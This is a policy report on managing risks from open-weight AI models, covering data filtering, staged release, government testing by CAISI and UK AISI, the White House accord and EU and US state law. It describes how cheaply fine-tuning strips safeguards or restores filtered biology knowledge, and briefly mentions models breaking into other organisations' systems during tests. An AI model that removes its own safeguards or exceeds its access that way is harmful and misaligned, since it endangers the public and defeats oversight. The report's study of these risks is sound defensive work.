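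A list of suspicious terms flagged 8% to 9% of the documents. The strictest filter deleted all of them. A milder filter used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones, so it removed only about 5% of that stage's documents. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The team then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about this kind of biology, after discarding questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology. On the original set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. In a harder version of the test, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance, and the team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

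To see whether the effect would last, the team fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards, but it did not change the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

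Filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, and did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard after training helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that someone who can already find the right passage may not gain much from the model.

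Removing the protection appears to be much cheaper than "10,000 steps" suggests. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that one fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* takes about 10 hours on a single advanced chip and costs about $50. They concluded that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The attack used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

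Several of these researchers also work at UK AISI. In their own experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. This made the models worse at viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

Recovery took more computation in larger models, from roughly 4 to 5 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) for a model with 650 million parameters to 14 to 24 for the largest. Filtering could therefore be a serious obstacle in much bigger models, but nobody has shown this yet. The researchers trained each model only once, and they measured skill at predicting proteins, which falls far short of the ability to make a virus.

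In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got better results by combining filtering with *tamper-resistant* training, which is meant to make unwanted skills harder to restore. During the main training, they repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text. Their model had 1 billion parameters, and they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to undo the combined method as to undo filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 attack, it would cost about $1,000, which might deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded group.

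All three studies dealt with biology or medicine, so it is less clear whether filtering would help with the attack code in the opening example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering out a whole field of science can give durable protection, but that filtering out narrower science topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity does not. It leaves open whether filtering would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

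Filtering is also little help if testers find the problem a week before release. It adds little expense when planned from the start, but applying it to a finished model means repeating the whole training run. One alternative, which also has to be planned before training starts, is to concentrate the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training and remove that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues noted that the developer could then keep the complete version for trusted users.

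### Staged release and holding weights back

In a staged release, the developer offers the model as a service first and publishes the weights later, perhaps after giving them to a few approved researchers. Mistral and Z.ai did short versions of this, lasting three weeks and two weeks. The first stage is useful only if the developer is willing to stop there. It would help if the developer said beforehand what result would cancel publication, for example a finding that attackers can retrain the model in a day to do something no other open model can.

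Giving weights to approved researchers is riskier than giving them accounts. Meta restricted the weights of its first Llama model to approved applicants in February 2023, and someone posted them publicly about a week later.

A developer that doesn't release the weights at all keeps every option a closed developer has. But this hurts people who need their own copy, such as safety researchers and hospitals that can't send patient records to an outside company. As with review before release, the benefit depends on what people can already download. Withholding the model achieves far more if GLM-5.3 can answer only five of the 40 dangerous requests than if it can answer 38.

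### What still helps when copies are public

A new version of an open-weight model mainly helps people who want the model to be safe. A company running an AI agent on open weights could download an update that makes the agent harder for outsiders to hijack, and hosts could switch their customers to it. But a detailed description of the fix may show attackers what to try on the old version.

A host such as Hugging Face can limit how far a dangerous model spreads by deleting its files. This helps most in the first hours, before many people have copied them. The host can find exact copies on its site by their checksums, but it would need other ways to find altered or compressed versions.

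Companies that run models for customers have more influence over large models than small ones. A model with 7 billion parameters can run on a good laptop without a host, but most people would have to rent machines to run one with 1 trillion parameters. A host can filter requests to the model, watch for misuse or stop offering it. An attacker could still rent machines and load a private copy. To prevent this, the cloud company would have to inspect what its customers run, and many customers would object.

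Removal also hurts defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who relied on GLM-5.2 after the attack on their company. Hosts could reasonably reserve removal for a model that goes well beyond the alternatives.

Warning defenders can reduce the harm from model copies that nobody can recall. If a model proves good at breaking into a common type of router, testers can use it to find the flaws and tell the manufacturer before they tell the public. The clearinghouse set up under the June executive order could pass on the fixes, and Anthropic has promised to take part. If the danger is biological, companies that make DNA to order could check suspicious orders more carefully.

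A precise warning about a flaw also helps attackers, so the order in which people hear about it matters. Manufacturers need the technical details first so they can have a fix ready when network operators hear of the flaw. Some operators can't install a fix, such as a hospital with an old scanner that no longer gets security updates. The hospital may have to disconnect the scanner from the network or replace it.

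## Publishing results and checking a company's claim to have been tested

The public learns much more about closed models from British government tests than from American ones. UK AISI publishes findings on named models, both open and closed. CAISI also tests closed American models, but every full evaluation it has published since it took that name in June 2025 appears to be of a Chinese model. When an American company says the government tested its closed model, outsiders often have only the company's account of what the testers found.

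### The halt in CAISI's publications

In June 2026, the week after Trump signed the executive order on frontier AI, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. CAISI kept testing internally.

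The halt was not complete. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 8 July, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came out on 23 July. Both models are Chinese, so officials may have wanted to stop only reports on American models, or they may have made exceptions. The stated reason for the halt weakened in August, when agencies finished the framework. But in November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. Congress had been asking since August why publication had stopped.

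White House officials also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hindustan Times. A missing government web page therefore doesn't prove that a company has no agreement.

Cairncross left the administration in November, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was his chosen successor, according to Al-Ahed News' *Pentagon Official Kirsten Davies Named New US National Cyber Director*. It is unclear whether she will let CAISI publish again.

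### Leadership, money and the White House

CAISI's last permanent director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would become its acting head. In November, the director of NIST was still doing both jobs.

CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year, but a $10 million federal loan spread over two years brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article also reported that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press put CAISI's regular budget alone at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The two comparisons are consistent, since both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. A bill before Congress in July, the AI Security and Innovation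 Act, would have written CAISI's duties into law and raised its funding to $20 million.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or have findings changed or toned down to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

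The dispute over Anthropic's Fable gives some support to the case for a testing office working closely with officials. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic had to switch it off, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's results had little influence on the decision. Officials might pay more attention to an office they deal with every week.

Closeness to political leaders doesn't have to end publication. UK AISI publishes results even though its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The greater danger in Washington is that officials can stop CAISI's reports without a public explanation, as they did in June, when CAISI still reported through the Commerce Department. A law requiring CAISI to publish a summary within, say, 90 days of a model's release would protect its independence better than changing whom it reports to.

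### What each institute publishes

CAISI and its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, appear to have published seven evaluations that focus on particular models.

| Model | Published | Type | Developer's testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Late 2024, with UK AISI | Closed | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | Late 2024, with UK AISI | Closed | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Open-weight | None known |
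| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Open-weight | None known |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Open-weight | None known |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Open-weight | None known |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, with UK AISI | Open-weight, tested before the weights came out | None known |

Five of the seven concern open-weight models, but those models are all Chinese too, so the count can't show that openness is the reason. The AI Action Plan's instruction to evaluate Chinese models probably explains the pattern better. An American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo would be a good test. If CAISI evaluated Ergo and kept the results private, nationality or Amazon's wishes would matter more than openness.

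CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but at most five were public, or about one in eight. The proportion could be somewhat higher if CAISI counts several tests of one model separately.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models do include some results for closed models, as comparisons. The GLM-5.2 report gave scores on ExploitBench, the test of attacking Chrome: 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. Two weeks later, the Kimi K3 assessment gave only an average for the leading American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, pointed out that CAISI did not name those models. The average doesn't show whether customers could already use the models or how much their scores differed.

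UK AISI gives more detail. According to Digital Today, it reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded at an average of 71.4% of UK AISI's hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. GPT-5.5 also took under 11 minutes to solve a reverse-engineering problem (working out how a program functions without its source code) that UK AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours. For its July study, UK AISI ran open and closed models through the same simulated attack on a company network. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

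Findings on closed models also appear in *system cards*, documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests, but these too contain more British findings than American ones. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Transformer inferred that the British institute is better at finding them. That may be right, but CAISI could also have found the same flaws or reported its findings in secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have described CAISI's work in blog posts, where they could choose which findings to mention.

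Publishing mainly on Chinese models also makes CAISI's comparisons harder to trust. In May it reported that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* replied that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. The two measures use different tests, so the disagreement doesn't prove bias. Full reports on the American models would help outsiders find out why the results differ.

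### Reasons for keeping results secret

Testers have good reasons to withhold part of a test. A report might reveal an unfixed flaw, secret information about how an enemy would attack, or a company's trade secrets in an unreleased model. Developers could train their models on published questions, and a company that expects an embarrassing report could refuse the next test.

Most of these reasons apply to details rather than to the whole result, and some stop applying over time. A government can publish a score without the attack code, and describe a flaw once the developer has fixed it. The risk that companies will stop cooperating is harder to dismiss when testing is voluntary, but UK AISI also depends on voluntary access and still publishes unflattering results about OpenAI's models.

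Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August about policy on access to models and asked for "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The same format would suit test results. The public could read which model the government tested and roughly how it did, and officials with clearance could read the rest.

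An outside body can still check results that have to stay secret. Under the executive order, the director of the NSA helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't rely on AI developers for money. An extra check would take time, which matters in a review of 30 days at most. It would also do little for the public's trust unless the centres could at least say whether they agreed with the NSA.

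The administration has so far resisted disclosing even the rules. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to give the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, key documents about the August framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

### A checklist for "tested by the government"

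A company's claim to have been tested has no fixed meaning. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight, which could get full marks on a test that checks only the booking, even if it made a serious mistake along the way.

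Six questions help to work out what a company's claim is worth:

1. **Which version did the government test?** An early checkpoint may be weaker than the released model, and a copy without filters may look more dangerous.
2. **What access did the testers have?** Google said in July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release, according to Forlini. Officials could therefore have tested the model, but the statement doesn't establish that they did.
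3. **How long did they have?** The useful number is the days between getting the model and reporting back. A week is too short for a reassuring result on long hacking tasks.
4. **Which risks did they test?** A good result in hacking is no evidence about biology.
5. **Who wrote the summary?** A developer can quote the testers' praise and leave out their complaints. A summary by the testers is better evidence, even if the developer saw it first.
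6. **What changed afterwards?** The company may have fixed what the testers found, or released the model as planned. If it changed the model, the testers should have repeated the relevant tests.

A company could answer all six in a few sentences without revealing a trade secret or helping an attacker. It could write, for example, "UK AISI tested the final model from 3 to 21 August, with our filters on and off, to see whether it would help with hacking or biological weapons. UK AISI's own summary is attached. We retrained two filters, and UK AISI then repeated the tests those filters had failed."

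### The checklist applied to GPT-6 Astra

Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI submitted Astra for government review answers none of the six questions. OpenAI's system card for Astra is the company's own account, so UK AISI's December test is a better source for the government's findings. The table applies the checklist to The Straits Times' report on that test.

| Question | What the article reports | What is missing |
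|---|---|---|
| Version | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with "none of the safeguards" that usually block help with attacks | Whether customers got the same weights |
| Access | UK AISI often gets access "prior to launch" | What access it had for this test |
| Time | GPT-6.2 Astra took "just over five hours" | How many days UK AISI had the models |
| Risks | An attack on "the IT network of a fictional company" | Biology, chemistry and other risks |
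| Author | UK AISI, in its own blog post | Whether OpenAI could comment before publication |
| Changes | UK AISI plans to test other companies' models | Any repair by OpenAI |

The five hours are how long the attack took, not how long the testers had access. According to other sources, UK AISI had also tested Astra before its September release and could read the model's reasoning, though that reasoning is weaker evidence for Astra than for older models. OpenAI described stricter limits on the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but these may have been in place before the December test, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI acted on the test's results.

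UK AISI's account is strong evidence that both models can carry out a difficult attack under the conditions described. It doesn't support a general claim that the British government found either model safe, and a company that advertised the test that way would be misleading its customers.

### The checklist applied to GLM-5.2

For Z.ai's GLM-5.2, too, the best source is the government's report. CAISI found that Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Without a government test, a company deciding whether to use the model would have had to look for other outside tests or run its own.

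| Question | What CAISI reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "the FP8 version of GLM-5.2", which stores the weights in 8 bits | Results with the trained refusals removed |
| Access | The weights, running on CAISI's "own cloud-based servers" | Help from Z.ai and its training data |
| Time | A report dated 8 July, 22 days after release | When testing started and finished |
| Risks | Hacking, hijacking and safeguards, including for biology | Ability to help make biological or chemical weapons |
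| Author | CAISI, with Z.ai's claims quoted separately | Any reply from Z.ai |
| Changes | None | Whether CAISI sent Z.ai its findings |

CAISI's report gives Z.ai's claims alongside its own results, so the disagreements are easy to see. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test.

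GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. But CAISI measured "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a long, confident answer with the wrong method would count against the safeguards as much as a correct one. The result therefore doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

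The report's cover date is also slightly misleading, because it gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, nine days later. CAISI must have finished or revised the report at least 31 days after the model came out, so readers may have waited longer than the cover suggests.

Z.ai strengthened the safeguards on its next model, GLM-5.3, before publishing the weights, but that may have had nothing to do with CAISI. The test did not fix the copies of GLM-5.2 that businesses were already running. Those businesses can still use the findings to decide which requests to filter on their own servers, starting with those about biology and writing exploits.

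## What developers answer for after release

Government testers can tell a developer what is wrong with its model, but in the United States and Britain they can't make the developer respond. A developer's duties after release come from other rules. In September 2026, six companies made non-binding safety promises at the White House. Several American states have passed laws with modest fines. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest because it lets the European Commission demand access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

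Most of these rules cover both open-weight and closed models. However, they rely heavily on the developer to notice that something has gone wrong, which is much harder with an open-weight model.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. First, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment for risks in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and keep the models from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.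 The provision on breaking into other systems followed testing accidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they "have to self-police", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and what the auditor examines, so two companies could both pass after very different checks.

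A company that broke its promise could still get into legal trouble if it deceived its customers, for example by advertising an outside audit it never had. The Federal Trade Commission can act against such deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group that Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

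The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The accord does not distinguish between open and closed models. It applies to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Meta and Nvidia signed it even though both publish model weights. They can monitor an open model while they train it, and an auditor can check how they tested it before release. After release, Nvidia can monitor Nemotron on its own servers but not on a customer's.

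The accord contains no substitute for monitoring those copies. An auditor could reasonably expect developers to do more work before release instead, such as training the model as an attacker might, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Mark Zuckerberg said the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed the accord. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, so a company can take part in government testing without joining the accord. Amazon has not announced a testing agreement, and it published the weights of its Ergo model two months after the accord was signed.

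Officials met the six companies on 3 December and set dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company should have formed its internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, so the first audits may only check whether each company follows its own procedures.

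### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, includes rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks. The law calls the company responsible for such a model its *provider*, meaning the company that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video.

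Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Publishing the weights can exempt a developer from providing the two kinds of documentation and appointing a representative. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page.

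The model must also be free for everyone, so a licence that charges businesses but not hobbyists would not qualify. Collecting personal data from people who want access also counts as making money from the model, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Posting the model on a site like Hugging Face doesn't by itself count.

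The exemption doesn't apply to a model with *systemic risk*, which the law associates with abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has these abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model isn't that capable. The developer then has to test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*.

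Some very large open-weight models may fall below this threshold because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of its training compute is 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 2.9 × 10^24, which is less than a third of the threshold.

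The Commission can still designate a model like this one based on its abilities, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power may matter more than the compute threshold for capable open-weight models. To use it well, the Commission needs good evidence of what a model can do, and tests like CAISI's and UK AISI's could provide some.

### How the Commission enforces the rules

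The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can require documents and evaluate a model itself. A developer can turn down CAISI or UK AISI without breaking any law, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses it access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the official text on the Commission's *Article 101* page. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of that, although the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate.

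The European Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *Article 93* page. The developer of a closed model can comply within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable, but no developer can recall published weights.

Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, so it probably gets the extra time. OpenAI's gpt-oss does not, because it came out three days after the cutoff.

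Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Nvidia, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either.

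Meta still has to obey the law, but it must prove its compliance another way and persuade the Commission that its method is adequate. Signing the code can also help a company facing a fine, because the Commission has to consider the company's commitments under the code when it sets the amount.

The Commission used its powers within a month, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests covered safety, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

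OpenAI can fairly easily answer a question about monitoring GPT-6 Astra, but it would have much less to report about gpt-oss. The requests are an early step and don't mean any company has broken the law.

In October the Commission confirmed that it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their models' attacks on other organisations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said a company that considers its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

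Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't apply to models that are still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This interpretation could lead to the first court cases between the Commission and AI developers. If the courts accept it, a developer could have to answer for accidents during a government's tests as well as during its own.

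### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. They must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

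SB 53 can apply to open-weight models, because it counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment. But its high threshold for training compute probably excludes many of them. The model in the example above would need about 35 times as much training compute to reach it. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

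New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar to California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its duties likewise depend on the developer's size and the model's training, and they still apply if the developer publishes the weights.

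Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits. For a closed model, an auditor can look at how the company handles misuse months after launch. For an open-weight model, most of the useful evidence comes from before release, such as whether the developer tested if its safeguards could be removed. An audit a year later can still find careless testing, but too late to fix the released model.

California passed laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This could eventually help with a weakness of the White House accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor.

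### Who answers for a modified model

Several parties may handle an open-weight model before it causes harm. The original developer trains it, someone else may modify it, a host distributes it and a business builds a product on it. The developer of a closed model usually trains, modifies and distributes it itself, or at least controls who does.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. Outsiders often don't know how much computing that was, in which case the limit is one-third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for other models, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

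Most developers who modify a model beyond the limit have duties only for their own changes, such as documenting them and summarising any new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, they take on all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing than the limit of one-third of the original training compute. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* cost an estimated $50, used 0.06% of the original amount of text, and took about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. It would have to be roughly 600 times larger to reach one-third. At the same price per operation, reaching the limit for a systemic-risk model whose training compute is unknown would cost about $13 million.

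The limit spares thousands of harmless developers a lot of paperwork, but it means that a person who deliberately removes a model's refusals and posts the result will almost never have a provider's duties. The EU could instead base the rule on what a modification does. That would cover people who openly publish dangerous versions, but it would also burden safety researchers, who remove refusals for good reasons, and criminals would ignore either rule.

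The original developer remains the provider of the model it released. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must assess the risks from its use. For an open-weight model, it is hard to do this honestly without considering what happens when people remove the safeguards. A developer that tested only the unaltered model would struggle to defend its assessment if the Commission asked to see it.

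A host usually isn't the provider, because it offers the model under the developer's name. The law treats a download or a cloud service as a way for the developer to put its model on the market. A host would be the provider if it paid another firm to develop a model and offered that model under its own brand.

The business that deploys the model answers mainly for its own product. The AI Office oversees the developers of general-purpose models and the products they build on their own models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. A bank that builds a customer-service agent on open weights, for example, has to decide which requests to filter and how long to keep records. With a closed model, the developer's filters and monitoring would add a second layer of protection. Because the bank doesn't have that layer, it should settle who will do the filtering and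 monitoring before the agent goes into use.

### The same attack with a closed and an open-weight model

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to break into a French hospital group and lock its patient records. The hospitals turn patients away for two weeks, nobody dies, and the repairs cost €20 million. In this example, the closed model and the original open-weight model are both above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

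In the first version of the attack, the criminal uses a closed model through a stolen account. The developer has a record of the requests and may notice the attack in progress. If it doesn't, the police can later ask it to search its records for commands matching those used against the hospitals. The developer can close the account and improve its filters. It also has to report the attack to the AI Office if it counts as a serious incident, and two weeks without a working hospital probably does.

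In the second version, someone downloads an open-weight model, trains away its refusals and posts the altered copy under a new name. The criminal downloads this copy and runs it on rented machines. The original developer sees none of this. The host can see that an account posted the model and that people downloaded it, but not what they did with it. The cloud company knows who rented the machines, or at least whose card paid for them, but normally doesn't inspect what its customers run.

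| Question | Closed model | Modified open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see how the criminal used the model? | The developer | Nobody except the criminal |
| Who must report the attack? | The developer and the hospitals | The hospitals; the developer only if it finds out |
| Whom can the Commission fine? | The developer, if it neglected its duties | The original developer, if it neglected its duties |
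| Who can cut off the criminal? | The developer | The cloud company, if someone tells it |
| Where does the chain break? | At the stolen account, which hides the criminal | At the hospitals, which can't tell which model attacked them |

In both versions, the Commission would need evidence beyond the attack itself to prove that the developer broke the law, such as evidence that it skipped a risk assessment or failed to report an incident it knew about. California probably wouldn't require a report in either case, because the damage is far below $1 billion and nobody died. The hospitals would have to tell the French data protection authority about the breach within 72 hours, but they might never learn that an AI model was involved.

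The second investigation runs into trouble early because the hospitals' records show the commands the attacker ran, but not what wrote them. Even if the police find the rented machines and recover the weights, the checksum won't match any file the original developer published, so investigators would have to compare the weights with those of well-known models. Fine-tuning often changes most weights only slightly, so they have a good chance of identifying the original model. Finding whoever modified it is harder, because the name on the hosting account may be false.

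Hosts could make this easier by asking anyone who posts a modified model to name the original, and by recording who posted it. Police could also send recovered weights to a government testing body, which could work out how the modifier removed the safeguards and tell the original developer. None of this would have protected the hospitals, but the developer could use the information to make its next model harder to alter.

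### When the developer is abroad

A regulator can easily find the developer of a well-known model, but may not be able to make it comply. The AI Act tries to address this by requiring developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there before they offer a model in the EU, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. A Chinese company could therefore release an open-source model just below the systemic-risk threshold without appointing anyone in the EU for regulators to contact.

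If the model does have systemic risk, the company needs a representative and has the same duties as OpenAI. But it could ignore a fine if it had no offices, bank accounts or paying customers in the EU. The Commission has far more influence over companies with a large European business, including Meta, even though Meta refused to sign the code. The Commission sent some of its first requests for information to Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Whether they reply fully will be an early sign of the Commission's influence over them.

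American states face the same difficulty. California's attorney general could sue a Chinese developer and win, but might have nothing to collect. A developer below the $500 million revenue threshold would also escape the heavier duties, no matter how capable its model was. The White House accord doesn't cover foreign developers, since all six signatories are American.

Regulators can more easily reach the companies that host or use the model in their own country. They could ask a host to take down a dangerous model, or require a hospital to keep proper records of what its AI system does. This puts more of the work on organisations that had no part in training the model and may know little about it. A hospital considering an open-weight model from abroad should ask whether the developer has a local representative and a way to report faults. If the developer has neither, the hospital should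 budget for finding and fixing problems itself.
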